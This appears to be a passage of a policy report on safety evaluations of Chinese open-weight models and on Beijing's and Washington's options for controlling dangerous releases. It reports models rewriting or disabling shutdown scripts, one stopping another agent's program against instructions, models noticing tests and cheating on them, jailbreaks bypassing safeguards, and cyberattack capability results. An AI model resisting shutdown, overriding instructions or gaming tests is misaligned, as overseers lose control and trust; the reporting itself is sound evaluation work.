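The newest large evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), covers the version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek launched on 13 August. DeepSeek paid for the work, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

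Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that Concordia ran 36 evaluations: 16 of capability, 13 of behaviour and willingness to do harm, and 7 of resistance to attack. They covered cyberattack, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For comparison, Concordia tested the April version of V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without extra guardrails, and in 12% with them. A customer of a well-guarded hosted service would therefore see a rate closer to 12%, while someone who downloads the model and adds no filters would see one closer to 40%.

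Concordia published this result on 25 November, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026). Some accounts date it to October, probably because they confuse it with a similar result for another model. On 27 October, Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) described 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, that model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests.

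Fangcun's figure fell to 2% when testers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. This suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task and had no strong aim of staying switched on. Fangcun similarly blamed a "drive to finish the job". Such a drive is less sinister and easier to correct than an aim of staying on, but an instruction doesn't always work. In a separate long task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory after testers had told it not to interfere.

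Concordia warns against overinterpreting its percentages, because V4 Pro often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested, including in the shutdown tests. It may have behaved better than usual, or responded to the scenario as fiction. The 40% is good evidence that V4 Pro will sometimes resist shutdown, but not a reliable estimate of how often it would do so in an office.

Concordia found that the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. In all five areas, its dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of both the best hosted models and the best open-weight models.

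That combination exposes a weakness in the policy DeepSeek published eight days later, which assigns levels by comparing abilities. On Concordia's results, V4 Pro would be at L1, the lowest level, in every area, including loss of control. The normal safety assessment for L1 is supposed to consider how a model tends to behave, so it might detect the shutdown problem. But the 40% result would not move the model to a higher level, where the ethics committee would have to approve publishing the weights.

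### How well Chinese models can hack

At least four organisations have tested GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Z.ai launched the model on 14 August and published its weights, according to NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI.

In the latest of these tests, published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported. If the predecessor was GLM-5.2, released in June, the improvement took Z.ai about two months. Progress isn't always that fast. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. But a reassuring test of one model can evidently go out of date within a few months.

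A day before the Japanese results, the AI security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in controlled simulations. This was Irregular's best recorded result for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Counting an attack as complete after one success is generous, since a model that succeeds 20% of the time has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts. The measure is still relevant because attackers can often try again.

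In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) drew the most alarming conclusion, that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, has a strong ability to build complete exploits (code that uses a software flaw to attack a system) by itself. Twelve days earlier, CAISI had found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

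If Anthropic is right, a Chinese developer faced a choice like Anthropic's in August, months earlier than the usual estimates of China's lag would suggest, and published the weights. GLM-5.3 is probably weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers say that the two models have the same kind of ability, but not that they are equally good, and GLM-5.3 succeeded in only three attacks out of 13. Even so, its release shows a more serious lack of restraint than the release of GLM-5.2.

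Anthropic's restraint still gave defenders some time. Its partners began using Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities four months before GLM-5.3 came out, and they found more than 10,000. Fasano and colleagues also note that defenders can use GLM-5.3 to secure their systems.

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes reported on 23 July, so outsiders can do at least a basic cyber test between a model's launch and the release of its weights. These are the main results from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with the American ExploitBench average from The Decoder:

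| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks in which the model could run any code it chose on the target, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

In ExploitBench, testers give a model known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model tries to turn them into working attacks. The network attack targets a simulated company network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2, the leading open model of the previous month, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack.

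With only one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones because it had a deliberate way in, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

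### Why general benchmarks are a poor substitute

It is risky to judge how dangerous a model is from its general benchmark scores. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five fields. V4 Pro scored 96% on problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on a set of difficult hacking puzzles, it scored only 32%, a partly estimated figure, against 71% for GPT-5.5.

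On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models released two months earlier. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, included some that are not public, and estimated the lag at about eight months.

To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from research on exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

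1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI scores models' ability on a scale where every 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

Chinese models don't always lag further behind American ones in hacking than in general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model's overall ability on par with GPT-5.2, an American model that was six months old, and its cyber ability on par with Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Two Chinese models with similar general scores can therefore need different precautions, and a developer can't tell which ones its model needs without testing for hacking directly.

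Outsiders have published less about biology. Concordia found that V4 Pro beat human baselines on some biological benchmarks. It might help people with laboratory problems or with interpreting DNA and protein sequences. Le Monde Informatique points out that the results do not establish that it could help with every stage of making a biological weapon. The results fit Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 risk report, in which the lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested had passed the early-warning line for biology and chemistry.

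Two Chinese projects could make such results easier to compare over time. Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform uses benchmarks and simulated attacks to track the risks of misuse and loss of control. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has a benchmark called ForesightSafety Bench. Repeating the same tests on each new model is the best way to tell whether a developer's safeguards are keeping up with its models' abilities.

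### How easily users can get past refusals

Every Chinese developer in these tests had poor results on refusals. In the tests by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out cyberattacks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Stan reports that FAR.AI, an American research group, found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas. CAISI gave the mildest verdict, calling GLM-5.2's safeguards and security "mixed".

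When Concordia's testers adapted their attacks to get round V4 Pro's safeguards, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Concordia also found that adding guardrails improved the model's resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

Concordia found the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro substantially safer than the April version. With guardrails, it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. It was also much more likely than the April version to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though still clearly less likely than the other models in the comparison. Those included GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so Chinese models differ from each other on this measure too.

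### Comparing like with like

A fair test of whether Chinese models are less safe would compare them with American models of similar ability, released in the same way. The main tests, newest first, made other comparisons:

| Tester | Chinese model | Compared with | Problem for a US–China comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | Its predecessor, two other Chinese models and GPT-5.6 Sol | The only American model is closed |
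| Fangcun AI | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | Earlier DeepSeek V4 models | No American model |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | Claude models with safeguards on | Mixes nationality with release type |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 and leading US models with safeguards off | Fair for capability, but no comparison of refusals |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April version | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 | Capability only |

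Chinese models seem about as good at hacking as American models of similar general ability. In CAISI's April test, the American GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 points overall, close to the Chinese V4 Pro's 800, and both solved 32% of the hacking puzzles. This comparison covers only one pair of models.

The Chinese models look worse on refusals, but much of the difference may come from how developers release them. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude models protected by the company's safeguards. An American open-weight model without outside filters, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, would be a closer comparison, and its refusals might also fail often.

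This excuse is weaker for Kimi K3. The institutes published their findings before the weights were due to be released, so they presumably tested a hosted model. Moonshot could have blocked dangerous requests on its own servers, as American companies do with their strongest models, but its safeguards didn't stop the testers. However, Kimi K3 was much worse at hacking than those American models, so it needed less protection.

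These tests don't show that Chinese and American models behave differently. Concordia's summary gives no shutdown rates for GPT-5.6 Sol or the other models, so it can't be used to rank them. American models have also misbehaved, as in the incident before OpenAI's August pause.

### Who ran the tests, and how

Nearly every tester had an interest in the result. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants tighter limits on China's access to chips. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and when it tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, it warned that they might pose risks to American national security. On the Chinese side, DeepSeek paid Concordia a fee, though it was agreed in advance and did not depend on the results. Fangcun AI helped Tencent test its Hy4 model before release.

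These interests conflict, which makes the points of agreement more believable. American testers might like to find weak safeguards in Chinese models, but an organisation paid by DeepSeek has no obvious reason to exaggerate the weaknesses. Both found that attackers could get past the safeguards. The claim that GLM-5.3 resembles Mythos Preview deserves more caution, because it supports Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos Preview and constraining Chinese developers, and the other tests show only that GLM-5.3 is unusually good at hacking for an open model.

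What a test covers also depends on how testers access the model. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented cloud chips and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. Concordia sent requests through an API and saw only the answers, so its results don't cover a version retrained not to refuse. The worst case for an open-weight model is therefore probably worse than Concordia's figures.

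Open weights also expose a developer to more scrutiny. AISI notes that some safety research, including work by its own Model Transparency team, requires access to the weights. Anyone, including a competitor or a foreign government, can download and examine an open model, but outsiders can study a closed American model only through the access its developer allows. This difference may partly account for more published faults in Chinese models.

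Test results could also depend on language, since a model may refuse a request in English and accept the same one in Chinese, or the reverse. Chinese developers have to pass a filing assessment aimed at the mainland public, so they have good reason to work hardest on safeguards for Chinese requests. Tests in English might therefore make their safeguards look weaker than they are for most of their users. But anyone who wants to misuse an open model can choose the language that works best. A good comparison would give Chinese and American models the same requests in both languages and report the worse result as well as the average.

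Models can also cheat on capability tests, which can make them look more capable than they are. Concordia noticed that V4 Pro sometimes searched for answers directly or exploited weaknesses in the test environment, though few exact shortcuts existed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a similar problem in Irregular's tests, which measured hacking ability and violations of instructions separately. Cheating is also worrying behaviour in itself, since an agent that breaks the rules of a test may break an employer's rules too.

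A poor result from an outside test shows that a model's safeguards are weak, but not whether its developer tested them. For example, among the few releases for which SemiAnalysis found published safety results, GLM-5.3 reportedly came closest to a proper assessment of dangerous capabilities. Z.ai may therefore have known that the model was good at hacking and published the weights anyway, or it may have tested less thoroughly than the outsiders did and underestimated the danger. A requirement for better tests might have changed its decision if it underestimated the danger, but if it already knew, only someone with the power to stop the release could have made a difference.

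## Would the Chinese government stop the release of a dangerous model?

The Chinese government could almost certainly stop a company from publishing a dangerous model, but it is much less certain that it would. It is not publicly known to have ever done so, and its first formal step towards controlling who gets Chinese models, draft export controls from October 2026, seems designed mainly to protect technology. Still, most of the few analysts who have made numerical estimates expect some state control over the first Chinese model equal to Mythos Preview.

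### Power without a procedure

Officials can suspend a hosted chatbot, but the filing system doesn't clearly cover open weights, so they have no obvious rule for stopping downloads. *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), from the consultancy Trivium China, noted in July that no existing mechanism gave regulators a standard way to block a model before release or decide who could have it. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, nonetheless thinks the government "certainly has the ability" to stop companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. Both can be right, because Beijing has often acted against technology companies without a standard procedure.

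According to the Carnegie Endowment, between 2020 and 2022 Chinese regulators suspended the payment company Ant Group's share offering at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. State entities took board seats at some companies, and the government wrecked a for-profit tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. An AI company that remembers these cases would probably withhold a dangerous model if an official telephoned and told it to. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, one contributor expects developers, who talk to regulators regularly, to seek informal approval before releasing one.

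This kind of power works only if an official learns about the danger in time. Z.ai has published weights within hours of announcing a model, which leaves officials almost no time to act.

### Did anyone judge the earlier releases to be safe?

Webster infers that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped these releases and didn't. But this follows only if officials considered the risk, and they may have allowed the releases because nobody assessed it. Aqib, of ChinaTalk, notes that the government doesn't seem to monitor new models for cyber or biological capabilities.

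The releases alone can't show whether officials assess leading models for cyber risk. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that they do, and that officials who assess models would allow 80% of releases. If nobody assesses the models, all of them are released. After three releases and no refusals, the probability that officials are assessing models falls to about 34%. A run of releases without refusals is therefore weak evidence that nobody is checking.

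Kimi K3 is the best evidence for Webster's reading. When Moonshot launched it on 16 July, the Ministry of Commerce had been discussing limits on advanced models with other companies for weeks. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July. The results of the British and American cyber tests had come out four days earlier, so officials had time to read them and intervene. They didn't, which suggests they were willing to tolerate a model of that ability, but doesn't show that they had tested it themselves or that anyone had considered biological weapons. The inference is weaker for DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, which came out before the talks became public.

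Officials could also have decided, without testing anything, that the risk was acceptable. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of such large models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China. The United States has the computing power, but it also has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for lone amateurs but less convincing for criminal groups, which, as ChinaTalk points out, could rent or buy enough chips. It also comes from an employee of a company that publishes its models' weights.

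### The Ministry of Commerce talks

On 7 July Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had spent the previous month meeting leading technology companies about restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, and the state planning agency was also involved, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*.

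The officials discussed both closed and open-weight models, including some that companies had not yet released. The possibilities they discussed included restricting future models to domestic use or barring their public release altogether. Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

Two people involved told the *Financial Times* that the ministry wanted to know how to stop the West from acquiring China's advanced technology and best start-ups, according to a summary in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. The ministry asked companies about limiting foreign downloads of weights and transfers of important training data, but would still let foreign customers use the models as a service. All of this comes from anonymous sources, but two news organisations reported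 it separately, and the ministry's later proposals are similar.

Those proposals came on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited items include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Other important large models are in the restricted category.

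AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft export controls would cover models containing restricted technology when a company deploys them overseas, but not access through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that the draft offers automatic licences for new open-source releases.

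Two items in China's proposed export controls come closest to a safety control. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the ministries would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. How much the controls restrict depends on whether officials apply them only to specialised tools or also to general-purpose models, which can often do both tasks. The controls would come too late for GLM-5.3, which people can already download. The exemption for public technology also gives developers a reason to publish before the rules are final.

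Exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The headline of AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) calls this an approval, which would suggest that somebody could have refused, but the text quoted in Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) describes only the completion of registration formalities. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers both open release and overseas licensing of some recent and forthcoming models. MiniMax M4, launched six weeks later, may be one of those models.

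The companies registered within six days, which left little time to test several models for dangerous capabilities, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone did. The controls were still proposals in early November, according to China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026), and the public comment period ended on 15 November.

### Why limiting foreign access may do little for safety

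A limit on foreign access protects Chinese technology fairly directly, because a foreign competitor that can't download the weights can't copy the model, adapt it or run it on its own servers. The effect on safety depends on who might cause the harm.

Such a limit would help somewhat against foreign hackers who want to attack Chinese networks, but they could still use the hosted version, and its safeguards might be as weak as Kimi K3's. The limit would not stop a criminal inside China who is free to download the weights, or a model that escapes control during training or while a Chinese company is using it.

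A domestic-only rule may not keep the weights in the country. Suppose 10,000 people in China download a model, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of passing it abroad. A leak is then almost certain, but if only 50 institutions get the weights, the chance is about 5%. The rule can therefore work only if few people in China get the weights, and then the model is no longer open in the ordinary sense. People outside China would also be safer, even if officials had only wanted to protect technology.

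Some Chinese scholars have proposed rules that depend more directly on how dangerous the technology is. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed at a roundtable convened by a court in May. Companies would file basic open-source technology with regulators, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and core technology related to national security would normally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants the government to bar developers from publishing weights that could help someone synthesise biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

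Like Chen's scheme, the October draft uses tiers, but its top tier depends on what data a model learned from and whom an agent serves. A model trained on ordinary public data and sold to ordinary customers could still be very good at cyberattack. Huang's proposal would catch that model, whereas the draft might license it automatically.

### What Beijing would gain and lose by restricting a model

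Beijing's best reason to act is probably that Chinese networks are vulnerable. ChinaTalk describes the cybersecurity of state-owned companies as notoriously poor. Chinese companies couldn't use Mythos Preview to fix their security flaws, so a model that anyone could download might do more damage in China than in the United States. Trivium China adds that attackers could use a Chinese model against third countries, which would blame China. Webster compares this blame to the recriminations over Covid.

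But he notes that China was already very vulnerable to American spying and sabotage, so it is hard to know what additional ability would alarm its leaders. He also points out that attackers need expertise and resources as well as a model. Beijing might therefore tolerate a model at Mythos Preview's level until someone did serious damage with it.

Webster thinks the Chinese government is unlikely to stop a release for fear that dissidents would use an open model to organise against the Communist Party, though foreign observers often expect this. His reasons are good. Anyone trying to reach large numbers of people in China has to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts. The best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and developers train some political restrictions into the weights. The security services would have a different reason to restrict a model, which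 is to keep a powerful hacking tool for themselves, but that would not make people outside China any safer from the Chinese state.

Open models also bring China large benefits. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and developers have built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Cheung and Wang. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, whose main offer to developing countries is access to models. Suddenly ending open releases would damage that offer.

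Scarce computing power also encourages Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power. A company that can't get enough chips to serve its users can let others run its models, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to the published weights. Publishing weights also helps overcome distrust abroad, because customers don't have to use the company's own servers through its API. A manager at Z.ai said of American customers that "people just don't accept your API".

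Cheung and Wang also argue that the government, banks and the military need to possess the weights so they can run models offline on classified data. This explains why Beijing wants Chinese models it can run itself, but not why everyone else should be able to download them. A developer could give the weights only to the institutions that need them.

The benefits come from Chinese models being good, cheap and easy to obtain, and most of these benefits would remain if Beijing held back only the few most dangerous models. On balance, that makes a narrow restriction much more likely than a general ban. State support has helped open models spread, but Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, saw no guarantee that this support would continue.

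However, the people who advise Beijing on whether a model is too dangerous to publish may want to publish it themselves. Lily, another of the ChinaTalk forecasters, says that everyone with the technical expertise to brief the government also has a stake in the AI race.

### Does control tighten when China feels strong?

The Carnegie Endowment's account of Chinese AI policy since 2017 could help predict what Beijing will do. It argues that leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it to promote growth when they feel behind. The economy also matters, because a strong one can better withstand a crackdown.

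| Period | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economic growth | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | About 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| 2020 to late 2022 | High | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies; new rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Low after ChatGPT | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Softer rules |
| From early 2025 | High after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak | Hard to predict |

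The theory explains 2023 well. In April the internet regulator published a draft that would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. Scholars publicly objected to the draft, and Baidu also lobbied quietly. By July, with youth unemployment having just reached 21.3%, the government had adopted a milder version. The economic planning body signed it second, ahead of five other agencies, and in China an early place in the signing order is a sign of influence.

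The theory is less useful for 2025 and 2026. Carnegie says that confidence and the economy had begun to push policy in opposite directions, for the first time since 2017. China Briefing put growth at 4.5% in the third quarter of 2026, which might favour looser rules. It's hard to say how confident the leadership was. Kimi K3 beat every rival on a leaderboard for one kind of programming, but Liang thought the shortage of computing power put China two years behind. Policy was also mixed, since regulators enforced their labelling rules more strictly while companies kept publishing weights.

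The timing of the Ministry of Commerce talks doesn't fit the theory well. They began about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which had just shown that China was behind in the ability that caused the most concern. Trivium China's simpler explanation is that Beijing saw Washington gain control over who could use American models and wanted the same control over Chinese ones. There is a precedent from 2020. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* recounts that China added AI technologies, including one for personalised recommendations, to its restricted exports three weeks after President Trump signed an order against ByteDance.

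The theory covers only four periods and can draw on either of two causes, so it can fit almost any history. It also mostly concerns control over information and companies. Beijing could tighten its rules on what chatbots say and still ignore their ability to hack. American actions and visible accidents probably better predict what Beijing will do about dangerous capabilities.

### What the forecasters expect

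Webster expects officials to restrict open releases only when they see security risks that outweigh the benefits and that they can't reduce in other ways. They might first require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data or train models to refuse more requests. He also thinks China has time because its models are behind American ones. If advanced AI causes an extraordinary accident, it will probably happen to an American company first, and Beijing can then block its own companies' next releases. This helps only if the Americans discover the danger and disclose it. The accident would also have to happen before Chinese companies release comparable models, and they are only months behind.

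Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, quoted in Shen (2026), thinks China may make "the same calculation as the US" as the cyber and biological risks of its open models approach those of Mythos. Trivium China thinks Beijing wants the power to control access, but that cutting off all new models could badly damage China's competitiveness. It doesn't give a probability that the government would stop a release.

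ChinaTalk's staff gave numbers in July. They considered three outcomes for a Chinese model equal to Mythos, and three of them gave complete sets of odds:

| Forecaster | Released with little intervention | Ministries and trusted companies get it first | Kept secret by the developer and the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
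| Average | 33% | 52% | 15% |

On average, they put the chance of some state control at about two in three. Jordan's main reason is that the benefits of open release are spread thinly, while the harms fall on security agencies that don't want to share their hacking abilities. Aqib gives more weight to the release of Kimi K3 "without any fuss". Lily thinks the leadership wouldn't withhold a model forever, because it wants Chinese developers to have the best tools.

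A fourth colleague, Irene Zhang, considered secrecy the most likely outcome, with a probability of 45%. China kept its early nuclear weapons and satellite programme highly classified, and she argues that a model is easier to hide than a factory. Staffing would make secrecy difficult, because China's best AI researchers form a small circle and many have worked abroad.

The evidence since July is mixed. There is no public sign that the government intervened before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's researchers likened to Mythos Preview. That is a reason to put the chance of little intervention somewhat above one in three. The October draft and the new registration requirement are reasons to lower that estimate, but by a smaller amount, because neither has stopped a release that we know of.

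### What to watch for

The forecasts are easier to check if "equal to Mythos" has a fixed meaning. One option is a model that matches Mythos Preview's results on the same simulated networks, with its safeguards off, in tests by someone other than the developer. The Chinese government could then respond in four main ways, which can overlap:

| Response | What outsiders would see | What else could explain it |
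|---|---|---|
| Early notice | The developer registers the model or gives it to a state tester before publishing the weights | Routine paperwork, with no test of dangerous capabilities |
| Delay | The developer misses its own date for the weights by weeks or months | A wish to sell the hosted version first, or technical problems |
| Domestic-only access | Ministries, state companies or vetted Chinese institutions get the full model; foreigners get a weaker version or a hosted service | Protection of technology, or a wish to keep a hacking tool |
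| No intervention | Anyone can download the full model within days | Officials judged the risk acceptable, or nobody assessed it |

The most likely response is a weak form of early notice, since registration already requires something like it. Such notice would be informative only if officials also received test results and had time to act on them. A short delay is the next most likely response, because it has few drawbacks and needs no new law. Limiting access to users in China would suit both the commerce ministry and the security services, so it's more likely than a complete ban.

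If Beijing restricts a model, three details would help show whether safety was the reason. The first is whether the limit also applies to ordinary users in China, because a limit only on foreigners would leave domestic misuse untouched. The second is whether officials would let the developer publish a version with weaker hacking abilities, which would make sense if they feared attacks but less sense if they wanted to protect the underlying technology. The third is whether Beijing lifts the limit once an equally dangerous foreign model is available to download, since the Chinese model would then add little risk.

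Outsiders may not see a restriction if officials act early enough, so forecasters should also watch for indirect signs, such as a leading developer that stops publishing its largest models but still publishes small ones, or researchers who suddenly stop writing about cyber capabilities. The press reported the July talks within about a month, so a decision affecting several companies would probably leak, though a quiet instruction to one company might not.

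## Could China and the United States check each other's restraint?

China and the United States could already check a promise not to publish the weights of models above an agreed level of danger, because anyone can download and test published weights. By early December 2026, neither government was publicly known to have made such a promise. They had agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but had left most of the details open.

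### From Mythos to a dialogue

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticised American restrictions on their AI industry. Many on the American side came away dissatisfied, according to Geopolitechs, and official contact then largely stalled. It revived after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On 24 April, a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when President Trump met Xi Jinping in May.

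At that summit in Beijing, the two sides discussed a protocol to stop criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. They signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

At the next talks, in New York on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Bessent had said he expected to cover shared risks and both open and closed models (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). The Americans proposed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the subject in a single sentence.

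Later that week, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions of the agreement. The American version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. Governments that describe the same agreement differently may also struggle to agree on which models are dangerous.

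In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is the most relevant public statement about the talks on the subject of precautions before release. But China's public summary of the dialogue didn't mention testing (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026), and the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

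Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). It's unclear whether the round of the dialogue planned for November took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

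Economic officials lead these talks on both sides. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the New York session as the first AI dialogue under the countries' trade consultation mechanism. These officials are senior and meet often, but they aren't specialists in testing AI, and they may be tempted to trade safety measures for concessions on chips or tariffs. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

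### Why Beijing worries about American models

Chinese officials fear that the United States could use Mythos as an offensive cyber weapon, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. They also resent that Anthropic denies China access to the model even for ordinary use. The report relies on unnamed sources, but the fear is reasonable, because Mythos Preview is good at hacking and the US government can get early access to such models. American officials have a similar fear about China. Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using.

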